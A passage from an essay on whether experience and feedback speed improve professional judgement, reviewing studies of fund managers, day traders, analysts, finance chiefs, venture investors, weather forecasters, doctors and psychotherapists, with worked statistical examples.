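Even a full year's feedback would be hard for one manager to interpret. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues pooled 783 portfolios to estimate the 0.80-point loss, and the standard error was still 0.20 points. If each portfolio contributed equally and independently, the standard error for one portfolio with an average record of about five years would be roughly 0.20 × √783, or 5.6 points. This calculation is rough, but the error is so much larger than the loss that a typical manager could not have detected the loss in their own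 results.

They recommend giving managers reports that compare their sales with the alternatives, and simple rules to help them sell. Di Mascio has a commercial interest in this kind of feedback because he works for Inalytics, which supplied the data and analyses managers' decisions for paying clients. His interest is no reason to distrust the trading records, but it makes an independent trial more desirable.

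Managers who studied companies closely and held concentrated portfolios were the worst at selling. Those who followed momentum, a strategy of buying shares that have recently risen, sold least badly. Selling is central to their method because they need to decide when a rise has ended, while a manager who looks for undervalued companies can more easily treat selling as an afterthought.

### Managers who have lived through a downturn

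The evidence so far concerns whether managers have skill, not whether they gained it through experience. Studies that compared long-serving managers with newcomers to find out got conflicting results. Golec (1996) reported that managers with longer tenure did better, while Chevalier and Ellison (1999) found no robust effect. Ding and Wermers (2009) found that long-serving managers did better in large funds and worse in small ones.

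Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2013), in *Learning By Doing*, explain why comparisons between veteran and new fund managers are hard to interpret. Fund companies dismiss some bad managers, which makes the remaining veterans look better. Some of the best managers leave for hedge funds, which makes the remaining veterans look worse. Newcomers may work harder to establish themselves, and age affects people in ways other than experience.

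Kempf and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing each manager with themselves across industries. They divided each fund's holdings by industry and counted how many severe downturns the manager had been through in each one. They chose downturns because they thought managers learn more in difficult periods than in calm ones.

Suppose a manager holds both banks and telecom companies, and has managed bank shares through a severe downturn but has never been through one in telecoms. The manager's intelligence, education, age and employer are the same for both groups of shares, as is the state of the economy. If all these things affect both groups equally, they cancel when one result is subtracted from the other:

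excess return on banks − excess return on telecoms = β × (bank downturns − telecom downturns) + luck.

Here β is the average benefit of having been through one more downturn. Kempf and colleagues estimated it from comparisons like this across many managers and industries.

In the 2013 draft, managers' risk-adjusted returns were 1.5% a quarter higher in industries where they had this experience. A simple comparison that did not hold the manager constant gave 1.2%. In a later draft, Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2014) reduced these estimates to almost 1.4% and 1.0%. Even 1% a quarter, or about 4% a year, is very large by the standards of professional investing.

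The benefit appears smaller in raw returns. According to the 2013 draft, a dollar invested in the experienced managers' industry holdings at the start of 1992 would have grown to about $5 by the end of 2008, compared with $4 for the inexperienced managers' holdings, a difference of about 1.3% a year. Much of the estimated advantage must therefore come from the adjustment for risk or the weighting of funds, so its size is less certain than the finding that experience helps.

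Several other results from Kempf and colleagues fit the idea that managers learned from the downturns. Each additional downturn helped less. Managers with experience of an industry bought more of a company's shares in that industry before good earnings news. Going through a quarter in which an industry did well, averagely or slightly badly had no detectable effect, and neither did downturns that the researchers assigned at random.

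Survivorship could still be part of the explanation. A manager who handles a banking crash badly may lose their job or stop buying bank stocks, so those who still hold them later may always have been good at choosing them. But in the 2014 draft, managers began to beat their peers only after the downturn. If the survivors had always been better, they should have been ahead before it too. They might have been unlucky before the downturn, but this comparison makes learning the more likely explanation.

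One reason managers can learn so much from rare downturns may be that each one produces many outcomes at once. Within a few quarters, a manager can see which of dozens of banks had too much debt or unreliable customers, and compare this with what they had believed about each bank. In calmer times, those weaknesses might stay hidden for years. If this is right, managers learn more from the detailed results of individual companies than from one bad return for the whole industry. Kempf and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

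The benefit was much smaller for whole funds. Kempf and colleagues scored each fund on its manager's experience across all industries. In the 2013 draft, the funds with the highest scores broke even after fees, while those with the lowest scores lost money. In the 2014 draft, the highest-scoring funds earned an excess return of 1.4% a year before fees. Experience seems to have made the managers better, but much of the gain went to fees, as Berk and van Binsbergen would expect.

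### Experience from an earlier career

Managers can also bring knowledge from a previous job. Cici, Gehde-Trapp and colleagues (2014), in *What They Did in their Previous Lives*, identified 1,469 people who had run a diversified American share fund on their own between 1996 and 2009. They searched company websites, official filings and newspapers, and found that 130 of these managers had worked in an industry outside finance, for more than five years on average. Like Kempf's group, they compared each manager's shares in a familiar industry with their other shares.

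Shares from industries where the managers had once worked returned about 3% a year more after adjusting for risk. The managers did not invest unusually large amounts in these industries, so they had not simply favoured what they knew. They were also better at increasing their investment in one of these industries before it did well. The advantage was larger in industries whose companies are hard to value.

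The managers' purchases in their old industries clearly did better than their other purchases. The difference was weaker for sales. Cici and colleagues attribute this to taxes and to habits such as the disposition effect, and it also fits Akepanidtaworn and colleagues' finding that managers put less thought into selling.

The gains emerged gradually, over three months to three years, as other investors came to understand what the manager had seen. Feedback on these investments was slow, but the managers may have gained the relevant knowledge where feedback was much faster. Cici and colleagues give the example of someone from a mining company who can judge a new drilling technique. An engineer who tries such a technique might know within weeks whether it works. If they later become a fund manager, they can use that knowledge without learning it from ten-year returns on mining shares.

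Experience of working in an industry could give fund managers a way around slow feedback, but the evidence for this is indirect. Better judgement is hard to separate from better contacts in the study, because a former mining engineer may also have friends in the industry who tell them things other investors don't know. Industry knowledge also doesn't help everyone. Cici and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which private investors traded shares in the industries where they worked and failed to profit. Professional investors may know better how to combine knowledge of a business with a judgement about its price.

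### Whether share prices offer anything to learn

Kahneman and Klein argued that public information gives almost no valid cues to how a stock will do. The purchases in Akepanidtaworn's data suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for selected professionals. These managers' portfolios beat the benchmark, and the stocks they bought did better than their other holdings. The two studies of industry experience also suggest that some investors have learned something useful. However, some of the managers' information may have been private, and Kahneman and Klein's argument applies only to public information.

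But the cues are weak. Suppose the yearly difference in return between a newly bought stock and the rest of the portfolio has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a plausible figure for a single company. An average gain of 1.16 points then means that about 51.5% of purchases beat the rest of the portfolio. A manager would need about 6,500 independent purchases to distinguish that from guessing, by the standard used earlier for investors' track records. The average manager in the study bought or added to about a dozen stocks a month. At that rate, 6,500 purchases would take about 45 years, even if every one were an independent bet.

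These managers therefore probably did not become good at buying just by watching which purchases made money. They might have learned from companies' quarterly results, from colleagues or from earlier jobs, and clients may have selected them because they were already good. Private investors may have some skill too. Imas, Jin and Lu find in their 2026 paper *Limited Consideration Sets and Financial Decision Making* that these investors tend to pick the better performers among the stocks they pay attention to.

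Fama and French's accounting implies that this kind of skill can spread only so far, and a cue loses its value as more managers learn it. This could explain why Barras and colleagues found so few skilled funds by 2006, although their method may have missed many. A manager who takes decades to learn a cue therefore risks learning it only after competitors' trades have moved prices to reflect it.

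## Learning in finance when outcomes take days, months or a decade

If slow feedback is the main obstacle to learning in finance, day traders should learn more from experience than fund managers do. A day trader buys and sells the same share within a day, so each result arrives before the market closes, and an active trader gets hundreds of results a year. Other people in finance wait three months, a year or a decade. Comparing these groups is only a rough test of how much delay matters, because they also differ in predictability, incentives and the kind of person who stays in the work.

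### Results by the end of the day

*Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. In an average month, almost 140,000 individuals day traded, nearly 1% of the adult population. As a group they lost 0.07% a day before costs and 0.24% after, and they lost money after costs in all 15 years. These figures include positions still open at the close, so selling winners first does not make the results look better.

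Some economists had argued that it can be sensible to start trading despite expecting early losses, because most beginners will find that they have no talent and quit, but the few with talent will profit for years. Barber and colleagues point out that this makes sense for an average beginner only if traders as a group make money. Suppose 100 people start each year. Ninety-five have no talent, lose $1 and quit after a year, while the other five make $1 a year for ten years. Over their trading careers, the 100 beginners make $50 and lose $95, for a net loss of $45. In any single year, the market contains 95 untalented beginners and 50 talented traders from the last ten years, so the group's yearly loss is also $45. If the same number of people start each year, a yearly loss for the whole group therefore means that the average beginner should expect to lose money over their trading career.

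Traders who see their results quickly could learn to trade better, or learn that they should stop. The second should be easier, since it only requires looking honestly at the account. Of Taiwanese traders who had day traded on at least ten days, 44% were still doing it a year later, and 15% after three years. Heavy losses made people more likely to quit, but moderate losses had little effect. Compared with traders whose past returns were just above zero, those who had lost 0.25% to 0.30% a day were only 6% more likely to quit at any given time, while those who had lost 0.85% to 0.90% a day were 72% more likely to quit.

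Among traders with at least 50 days of experience, 95.3% of those who had lost money overall traded again in the next 12 months, compared with 96.4% of those who had made money. Past losses were a good predictor of future losses. Traders who had lost money over the previous year while trading on more than 80 days lost again, as a group, on about three days in four. The published version of *Learning, Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2020) attributes 74% of day-trading volume to people with a history of losses.

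These traders may have taken too much credit for their successes, as in Gervais and Odean's model, or they may have enjoyed trading enough to pay for it. Barber and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They doubt that a taste for lottery-like gambles explains much, because buying and holding one volatile share would give a better chance of a huge gain with far less effort.

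A few day traders clearly had skill. In *The cross-section of speculator skill*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) ranked Taiwanese day traders by their returns in one year and followed them into the next. The top 500 then earned 0.38% a day after fees, while the bottom-ranked traders lost 0.29%. Less than 1% of day traders were predictably profitable, but their success shows that short-term trading offers something to learn, or at least a lasting advantage. It does not show that they gained this advantage through practice. Profitable traders with more recent experience did better than those with less, which could mean that they had improved or that weaker traders had left.

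### Improving or dropping out

In *Learning by Trading*, Seru, Shumway and Stoffman (2010) used nine years of individual investors' records to distinguish investors who improved from those who quit. Some investors did improve with experience. Others learned that their ability was poor and stopped trading, which accounted for a substantial part of the total learning. Seru and colleagues conclude that earlier research greatly overestimated how quickly investors improve because it ignored those who quit.

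Suppose that 60 of 100 new investors lose 4% a year, the other 40 break even, and their returns never change. The average return is −2.4%. If half of the losing investors quit, the average for those who remain rises to −1.7%. A researcher comparing beginners with veterans would find that the veterans' returns were 0.7 percentage points higher, though no individual had improved. To detect real improvement, the researcher has to compare the same people's earlier and later results and account for people being more likely to stay after a lucky spell.

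Brazilian data suggest that persistence does not turn beginners into successful day traders. In *Day trading for a living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian equity futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) between 2013 and 2015 and continued for at least 300 days. Of these traders, 97% lost money and 0.4% earned more than a bank teller. The researchers found no evidence of learning. A later version of the study counted 1,551 such traders, of whom 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage, according to BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would've Done Better With 9-to-5 Job*.

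The most successful trader averaged $310 a day with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days this gives a t-statistic of

(310 / 2,560) × √300 = 2.1.

If 1,551 people with no skill and no costs had traded for 300 days, about 28 of them would have had a t-statistic at least as high as the top earner's. So even the top earner's record is not convincing evidence of skill.

Finance Magnates, a trade publication, reports that about 30% of the Brazilians who traded for only one day made a profit, compared with 3% of those who traded for more than 300 days. This difference can occur even if traders neither improve nor get worse with practice. Suppose a trader's average daily loss is always 0.11 of the standard deviation of their daily results. They will make money on about 46% of days but have only a 3% chance of being ahead after 300 days, because a small disadvantage adds up faster than luck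 does. The one-day figure may be below 46% because people who lost on their first day were more likely to give up.

Even with a result every day, a trader with this disadvantage would need about 330 trading days, more than a year, before their losses reached a t-statistic of −2, which is clear evidence that they lose money on average. An investor who makes a few decisions a year might need decades to get evidence that clear.

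Later entrants to the Brazilian market did no better. Chague and Giovannetti (2025), in *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil*, counted 968,512 people who day traded futures between March 2020 and the end of 2023. Together they lost money on 96.4% of days, and their losses came to 9.9 billion reais before costs, or about 10,200 reais each. No occupation made money on average. Doctors lost about 34,900 reais each, and hairdressers 5,500. Chague and Giovannetti attribute the losses to competition with financial institutions that have faster technology, better information and specialist staff.

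Day traders get much faster feedback than the fund managers whose purchases beat their other holdings, yet most of them do worse, so slow feedback cannot explain their poor results. Day trading probably has lower validity, since a beginner has few reliable cues to where a price will go in the next hour. Trading costs also consume much of any small advantage. Selection differs too, because clients and employers choose fund managers, while anyone with an account can day trade. Incentives also differ if some people trade for fun.

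Day traders with poor results may still be learning about prices, because profit also depends on how good their competitors are. If every trader improved equally, none would make more money. But competition does not stop traders from learning that they are losing, and in Taiwan, experienced traders who had lost money continued day trading at almost the same rate as those who had made money.

### Quarterly earnings and share-price targets

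Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and share prices. They can check a forecast of the next quarter's earnings against the company's accounts within months, and an analyst who follows 15 companies gets 60 of these direct checks a year. Share-price targets are usually for 12 months ahead. Since the same analysts often make both kinds of forecast for the same companies, comparing their earnings forecasts with their price targets holds more things constant than comparing day traders with fund managers.

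In *Do Security Analysts Improve Their Performance with Experience?* (1997), Mikhail, Walther and Willis tested whether analysts learn by doing. They measured experience as the number of earlier quarters for which an analyst had forecast a particular company's earnings. In *The Effect of Experience on Security Analyst Underreaction* (2003), they identified one way experience could make earnings forecasts more accurate. Analysts tend to underreact to a company's previous earnings, and those with more experience of the company underreact less.

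Quarterly results can help analysts correct such an error. Suppose that when a company earns 10 cents a share more than expected, 4 cents of the surprise typically carries over into the next quarter. An analyst who raises the next forecast by only 1 cent will be 3 cents too low on average, and the same underreaction to a 10-cent shortfall will leave the forecast 3 cents too high. Because the error repeats in a recognisable pattern, someone who follows several companies for a few years has a reasonable chance of noticing it.

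But the same selection problem arises here as with traders. Analysts who are bad at forecasting a company may stop covering it, leaving behind experienced analysts who were always good at it. Jacob, Lys and Neale (1999), in *Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts*, found that experience was no longer associated with accuracy once they accounted for each analyst's aptitude for forecasting the particular company. The same was true among analysts whose experience they could measure accurately, so poor measurement is unlikely to explain the result. Accuracy was also associated with the characteristics of the brokerage house, so some of what looks like an analyst's skill may come from their employer.

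Clement, Koonce and Lopez (2007), in *The roles of task-specific forecasting experience and innate ability*, describe considerable debate about what an analyst's experience measures. An analyst who has covered a company for ten years may have seen several kinds of events many times, or hardly any events at all. Counting quarters gives both the same amount of practice. The finding about underreaction still makes some learning plausible, because underreaction is a specific mistake that quarterly results could correct. But if the analysts who underreact most stop covering a company sooner, the same pattern could appear without anyone learning.

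Price targets are much less accurate. *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?* (Bradshaw, Brown and Huang, 2013) studied 12-month targets from 2000 to 2009. The targets missed the eventual price by 45% on average, and the returns they implied were about 15 percentage points too high. Some analysts were consistently more accurate than others, but the differences were too small to matter much economically.

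Much of the 45% error is probably unavoidable. If a share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, a forecaster who knew its true expected return would still miss by about 32 points on average, so a single error of that size is weak evidence about the forecaster's skill. But an analyst whose targets are 15 points too high on average could discover this upward bias by averaging the errors in many past targets.

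An analyst can also make the record look better by choosing when to check it. Bradshaw and colleagues found that 38% of targets were met at the end of the 12 months, but 64% were met at some point during them. Random price movements would produce a gap like this. Suppose a price wanders up and down with equal probability, and the target is above the starting price. Once the price touches the target, it is equally likely to finish above or below it. The chance of touching the target is therefore twice the chance of finishing above it:

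P(touches the target) = 2 × P(finishes above the target).

A price with a 38% chance of finishing the year above an analyst's target would have a 76% chance of touching the target along the way. An analyst who remembers every touch as a success will believe that most of their targets were right, even though most were not met at year end.

Evidence from other countries is more favourable to analysts. Bilinski, Lyssimachou and Walker (2012), in *Target Price Accuracy*, studied 16 countries from 2002 to 2009 and found almost the same average error, 44.7%. But in 74.5% of cases the targets were at least as accurate as a forecast that simply repeated the previous year's return. Analysts who had been accurate before tended to be accurate again, and those with more experience of a company made smaller errors, though their targets were no more likely to be reached during the year. The results on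 experience may arise because good forecasters stay with a company longer, an objection that Jacob and colleagues raised about earnings forecasts.

Bilinski and colleagues also found that analysts' price targets were more accurate in countries where companies disclose better accounting information. On average, national differences in law and regulation affected accuracy more than differences in analysts' skill. So the information available to analysts matters at least as much as how long they have practised.

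The evidence of learning about prices may be weaker for reasons other than the longer delay. Setting a price target is harder, because an analyst who understands a business may still be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Incentives may also differ. Bilinski and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Bradshaw and Brown, who argued that the accuracy of price targets affects neither analysts' pay nor their careers. Investors do not seem to reward accuracy either. Bradshaw and colleagues found that share prices reacted no differently to new targets when the analyst had recently been accurate.

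A better test of delayed feedback would compare the same analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings for the next quarter with their forecasts for several years ahead. This would keep the subject the same, although distant earnings are also harder to predict.

### Finance chiefs and the range of market returns

Chief financial officers also make forecasts that take a year to resolve. In each quarterly Duke survey, they estimate the return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. They also give a low figure, which they see a 10% chance of the return falling below, and a high figure, which they see a 10% chance of it exceeding. The return should therefore land between the two figures 80% of the time.

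*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey) analysed more than 13,300 of these forecasts and found that only 36% of the ranges contained the return. Executives whose ranges for the market were too narrow tended to make the same mistake about their own companies. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to see whether executives learned from their errors. In its data, 36.8% of the ranges contained the return in surveys up to mid-2011, and 24.0% did after that. The early surveys include one from 2008 in which none of the 280 executives gave a range that contained the return.

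The executives expected the market to return 5.0% a year, which is what it returned between 2000 and 2018. But their ranges were only 14.3 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of yearly returns since 1950 covered 40.6 points. If yearly returns follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 17.1 points, a 14.3-point range centered on the average will contain the return about 32% of the time. Boutros and colleagues found that the executives' ranges contained the actual return 31.5% of the time overall, so the narrow ranges are enough to explain the misses.

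Many executives answered the survey repeatedly, so Boutros and colleagues could compare each person's range before and after they learned the result. They had 4,643 pairs of forecasts made a year apart. In about 70% of the pairs, the return fell outside the first range. Half of the executives who missed then gave a wider range. Their next range contained the return 29% of the time, which was better than the 19% for those who did not widen theirs but still far below 80%.

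After allowing for differences between people and survey dates, Boutros and colleagues estimate that an average executive widened their range by 2.0 points after a miss and narrowed it by about 5.6 points after a hit. These figures suggest why the problem persists. Suppose the executive's ranges contain the return with probability h. On average, the range stops changing when the widening after misses balances the narrowing after hits:

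2.0 × (1 − h) = 5.6 × h, so h = 0.26.

By this rough calculation, the ranges settle at a width that contains the return about a quarter of the time. To settle at 80%, executives would have to widen their ranges four times as much after a miss as they narrowed them after a hit. They actually widened them about a third as much as they narrowed them. Some of the narrowing may not be a response to the hit, because an unusually wide range is more likely to contain the return, and the executive's next range would probably be closer to their usual width anyway. But the calculation shows how people can respond sensibly to every result and still never become calibrated.

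The executives also responded less to misses as they made more forecasts. Those who missed with their first forecast widened their ranges by about 3.0 points, but by the ninth forecast a miss had no effect. Executives who started with the narrowest ranges, less than 10 points wide, widened them by only 0.3 points after a miss, while those who started with ranges of more than 20 points widened them by 7.4. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people update their beliefs correctly but start out too certain about how much the market varies, and the more certain they are, the more easily they treat a surprising year as a fluke.

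Yearly results should be enough to correct this error. A well-calibrated forecaster has only a 0.8% chance of missing three independent years in a row. On average, about five or six independent results would favour a 31.5% hit rate over an 80% one by 20 to 1. But the survey is quarterly, so an executive can make nine forecasts in little more than two years. Those forecasts overlap heavily, so someone who stops adjusting by the ninth may have seen only two or three separate years.

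The executives also had no need to wait, because anyone can look up past market returns and see in a few minutes how much they vary. Merton's work showed that volatility is much easier to estimate than the average return, yet the executives misjudged volatility. Neither the delay nor low validity explains this error well. A lack of incentive may explain it better, because a finance chief is paid to run a company's finances and suffers little if a survey answer proves overconfident. The executives who kept answering may also differ from those who stopped, which could affect the results, but comparing each person's own forecasts removes much of this problem.

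### Start-up investments that take years to resolve

Venture capital firms raise money from clients and invest it in young companies, usually through funds planned to last about ten years. Angel investors put their own money into companies that are often even younger. Both expect many of their investments to fail and hope a few successes will pay for the rest. A venture capital partner who makes two investments a year may therefore see only a handful of large successes in a career.

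Suppose an unskilled investor has a large success with 10% of investments and a skilled one with 15%. A test that passes 5% of unskilled investors and 80% of skilled ones needs about 250 independent investments. At two a year, this would take one partner 125 years. A firm with ten partners investing at that rate could make 250 investments in twelve or thirteen years, but would then have to wait several more years for the last results.

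Even so, experienced investors in start-ups may have some useful intuition. *Managing the Unknowable* (Huang and Pearce, 2015) combined interviews with angel investors, an experiment and a follow-up of real ventures. The investors described a "gut feel" that blended analysis with intuition, and they made the final decision by intuition. Their assessments of the entrepreneurs predicted which ventures would be extraordinarily profitable four years later.

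This seriously challenges the idea that nobody can develop good intuition where outcomes are slow. But the investors could have learned to judge people in earlier jobs, where they saw colleagues succeed or fail within months, rather than from the outcomes of their investments. Four years is also less than half the life of a typical venture fund. And if the entrepreneurs who impressed investors found it easier to raise money or get help, the favourable judgements may have contributed to the success they predicted.

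Shepherd, Zacharakis and Baron (2003), in *VCs' Decision Processes*, found that more experience among venture capitalists was associated with better decisions up to a point, and with worse ones beyond it. Long experience may make people rely more on habits that served them well in the past, even as industries change. The more experienced investors may also have started their careers with different training or different companies to choose from. It is hard to separate these explanations by comparing people with more and less experience.

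Some venture capital firms consistently outperform others, which looks like stronger evidence of skill. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, examined individual investments to find out why. They counted an investment as a success if the company held an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. For each additional public offering among a firm's first ten investments, its later investments were predicted to have a rate of public offerings as much as 8% higher, although this advantage faded with time.

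Much of the initial success came from investing in the right places at the right times. The successful firms did not go on choosing good places and times, as they should have if this had been a skill. Instead, they moved towards later funding rounds, when companies have had more time to prove themselves, and invested alongside larger groups of other firms. Nanda and colleagues suggest that early success gives a firm a reputation, which brings it better opportunities.

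Suppose two investment firms choose at random from the companies that approach them, and at first 20% of those companies will succeed. One firm gets lucky with its early investments, which attracts promising entrepreneurs, so 30% of its later candidates will succeed. It will then outperform the other firm for years, even though both still choose at random. Its partners will see a long run of good results and have good reason to trust their intuition. The firm's reputation benefits clients by bringing in better deals, but persistent returns are weak evidence that the partners have learned to recognise good companies.

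### Private funds whose results are still unknown

Clients have to judge private funds before the results are complete. A firm usually raises its next fund three to five years after the last one, while the earlier fund still holds most of its companies. Clients see an interim return that depends partly on the firm's own estimates of what those companies are worth.

Kaplan and Schoar (2005), in *Private Equity Performance*, found that firms whose funds did well tended to do well again with their next funds. This was true of venture capital funds and of buyout funds, which buy established companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Good performance is much less persistent among mutual funds, but this does not mean that slower feedback produces more skill. A mutual fund has to take money from anyone who wants to invest, and growth then reduces its returns. Private firms can turn clients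 away, and a respected one may be offered deals that others never see.

*Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2020), an update with later data, again found persistence in the final returns of successive funds. The researchers then replaced the earlier fund's final return with the return that clients could see when the firm was raising its next fund. Little or no persistence remained for buyout funds, but some remained for venture capital funds.

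The delay clearly does harm here. A buyout firm's final record on one fund helps predict how its next fund will do, but clients have to decide whether to invest in the next fund before that record is available. Harris and colleagues' results, though, concern how well clients can choose firms, not how well partners learn to choose companies. Partners know far more about their companies than the interim return shows, and may be able to learn from that detail before the fund closes.

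### How far speed explains the differences

Across these groups, people who see outcomes sooner do not reliably learn more. Day traders get results fastest, but the evidence that they improve is the weakest. Finance chiefs could correct their main error without waiting for outcomes, but most barely try. Analysts seem to learn more about quarterly earnings than about yearly prices, as expected if slow feedback hinders learning, but earnings are also easier to forecast and the results are easier to interpret.

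None of the comparisons varies only the delay, so they cannot isolate its effect. They do show that faster feedback alone would not make most investors skilled. Delay is more likely to be the main obstacle where useful cues exist and people want to learn them, as may be true of some start-up investors. Those investors are also the hardest to study, because researchers have to wait just as long for the outcomes.

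| Judgement | When the outcome arrives | Number of outcomes | Validity of the available cues | Observed learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day trades | Within a day | Hundreds a year for an active trader | Very low for most traders, though a few profit consistently | Some investors improve and others quit, but many experienced losers continue |
| Analysts' earnings forecasts | Within months | Four a year for each company | Moderate, since past earnings help predict later ones | Experienced analysts underreact less, but aptitude may explain their greater accuracy |
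| Analysts' price targets | One year | One separate result a year for each company | Low | Weak or disputed |
| Finance chiefs' market ranges | One year | One separate result a year, plus decades of public data | High for the width of the range, low for the return itself | Ranges widen after a miss, but far too little |
| Angel and venture investments | About four to ten years | Dozens in a career, with few large successes | Uncertain, though angels' judgements of entrepreneurs predicted some successes | Experience may help up to a point, and lasting success may reflect better deals |

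## Weather forecasters, doctors and psychotherapists

Weather forecasters know by the next day whether it rained, while doctors often never learn what became of a patient. Psychotherapists may see a patient every week, but they usually lose touch when treatment ends. These professions also differ in how predictable their work is and in how people train for it, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of feedback. Psychotherapy researchers have come closer to isolating it by giving therapists regular data on some patients' progress and not on others'.

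### A forecast and a result every day

In 1965 the US National Weather Service began adding a probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Meteorologists use "reliable" to mean well calibrated.

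Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. By tomorrow night, a rain gauge shows whether it rained, and the forecaster can calculate the forecast's Brier score. The forecaster has already made the next forecast by then. Few of the distortions that mislead investors can affect this feedback. The forecast doesn't affect the rain, and the gauge records the result whatever the forecast was, so no cases are missing. Everyone does have to agree on what counts as rain. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, ran experiments with forecasts for a single point and for a whole area, which can differ because a shower may miss the gauge but fall elsewhere in the area.

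Forecasters can discover a bias quickly. If someone states a probability q when the true frequency is p, the number of forecasts needed to expose the error is about

(1.645 × √(q(1 − q)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (q − p)²,

by the same standard as for investors' track records. A forecaster who says 30% when the true figure is 15% needs about 50 such forecasts. At 60 a year, that takes ten months.

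It is harder to learn to estimate the chance of hail than the chance of rain. A forecaster who says 10% when the true figure is 5% is also doubling the probability, but needs about 180 forecasts to discover the error. If hail is a serious possibility on only 20 days a year, that takes nine years. Hail also tends to fall in narrow strips, so a storm over empty fields may go unreported and make a good warning look like a false alarm. The same forecasters should therefore be less well calibrated for hail than for rain, although the results arrive equally fast for both.

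Weather forecasters do well partly because they get prompt feedback, but also because today's weather contains valid cues to tomorrow's and they have statistical help. According to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), the Weather Service was by then also using statistical procedures to produce probabilities for many kinds of weather. Forecasters could consult these before giving their own, so some of their calibration may have come from the statistics. But valid information is not enough by itself. Finance chiefs could have looked up how much the stock market varies, but nobody made them compare a forecast with a result every day, and their ranges were still far too narrow.

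### What doctors do not find out

The way hospitals divide work can keep doctors from learning what happened to their patients. An emergency doctor may admit a patient with suspected pneumonia and hand over to a colleague four hours later. If the ward team then finds a blood clot in the lung, the first doctor may never hear of it. A family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist depends on the specialist to write back. A patient who gets worse after leaving hospital may go to a different one, perhaps because they have lost confidence in the first. The neonatal nurses described earlier were better placed to learn from outcomes because they could watch an infant recover or get worse.

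Suppose an emergency doctor sends home 1,000 people with stomach pain, and 20 of them have a serious illness that the doctor has missed. Twelve go to other hospitals. Eight come back, but the doctor is on duty for only two of them. Unless a colleague tells them about the other cases, the doctor will think they missed a serious illness in one of every 500 patients they sent home, when the true rate was one in 50. Two cases are also too few to show what the 20 patients had in common.

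### Longer in practice, lower quality of care

If doctors learned well from practice, more experienced doctors would give better care. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how the quality of doctors' work varied with their age or years in practice. In 45 of them, older or more experienced doctors did worse on at least some measures and better on none.

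| What researchers measured | Evaluations | Longer-serving doctors did worse on some or all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' outcomes | 7 | 4 |

Only two evaluations found a consistent or partial advantage for longer-serving doctors. Two more found that performance rose with experience and then fell, and 13 found no association.

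Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors learn their methods in training and do not regularly update them. In one of the studies they reviewed, 1,211 doctors answered questions about heart attack treatments. Doctors under 40 were more likely than older ones to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in one that trials had discredited.

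Doctors could hardly have learned this from their own patients, even with complete records. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate after a heart attack from 12% to 9%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,300 patients with the drug and 1,300 without it. A doctor who treats 50 heart attacks a year would need 52 years to see that many patients, and would have to withhold the drug from half of them. A benefit of this size matters a great deal to patients, but one doctor couldn't notice it, so doctors have to learn about it from trials.

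Missing outcomes are a less convincing explanation where the result is quick and obvious, as in heart surgery, where surgeons generally know when a patient dies after an operation. Choudhry and colleagues describe a study of 275 heart surgeons and 83,547 bypass operations in which the patients of surgeons with more years in practice had somewhat higher death rates, after adjusting for differences between patients (a correlation of 0.22). In another study, of 39,007 heart attack patients, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated, but the standard error was 0.27%, so the true figure could be close to zero.

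These studies mostly compared doctors of different generations at one time, so they do not establish that individual doctors got worse. Younger doctors trained when medicine relied more on trials and guidelines, and may keep that advantage as they age. Following guidelines is also different from having good intuition. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that older doctors may be better at diagnosis or at handling complex cases, which nobody had rigorously assessed. The review is therefore good evidence that years of practice do not keep a doctor's knowledge current, but it provides little evidence about skilled intuition or what doctors would learn if they heard what happened to their patients.

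### Whether psychotherapists improve

Psychotherapists spend hours with each patient, but much of what they see is ambiguous. A patient who reports feeling better may just be polite, and one who stops coming may have recovered or given up. Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Psychotherapy*, argued that psychotherapy had not demonstrated any expertise as a profession, because therapists with more experience did not make better clinical decisions or get better results. They blamed this largely on a lack of good information about outcomes.

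In a follow-up article, *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2015), Tracey, Wampold and colleagues set out three comparisons that therapists need to make: whether a patient has improved since the last session, whether that patient is doing better than the therapist's other patients, and whether the therapist's patients do better than other therapists' patients. They also wanted therapists to find out how patients were doing six months to a year after treatment, which therapists rarely do.

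Several psychologists objected, some arguing that experienced therapists think about cases differently from beginners, or that supervision already helps therapists improve. Tracey and colleagues answered that nobody had linked the difference in thinking to better results, and that therapists get most of their supervision during training. In *Therapist Expertise in Psychotherapy Revisited*, Hill, Spiegel and colleagues (2017) argued that the problem was how researchers defined expertise. They proposed eight criteria, including skill in sessions, reputation and self-assessment as well as patients' outcomes. They also pointed out that much of the evidence against therapists came from tests of clinical judgement, such as diagnosis, rather than from therapy itself.

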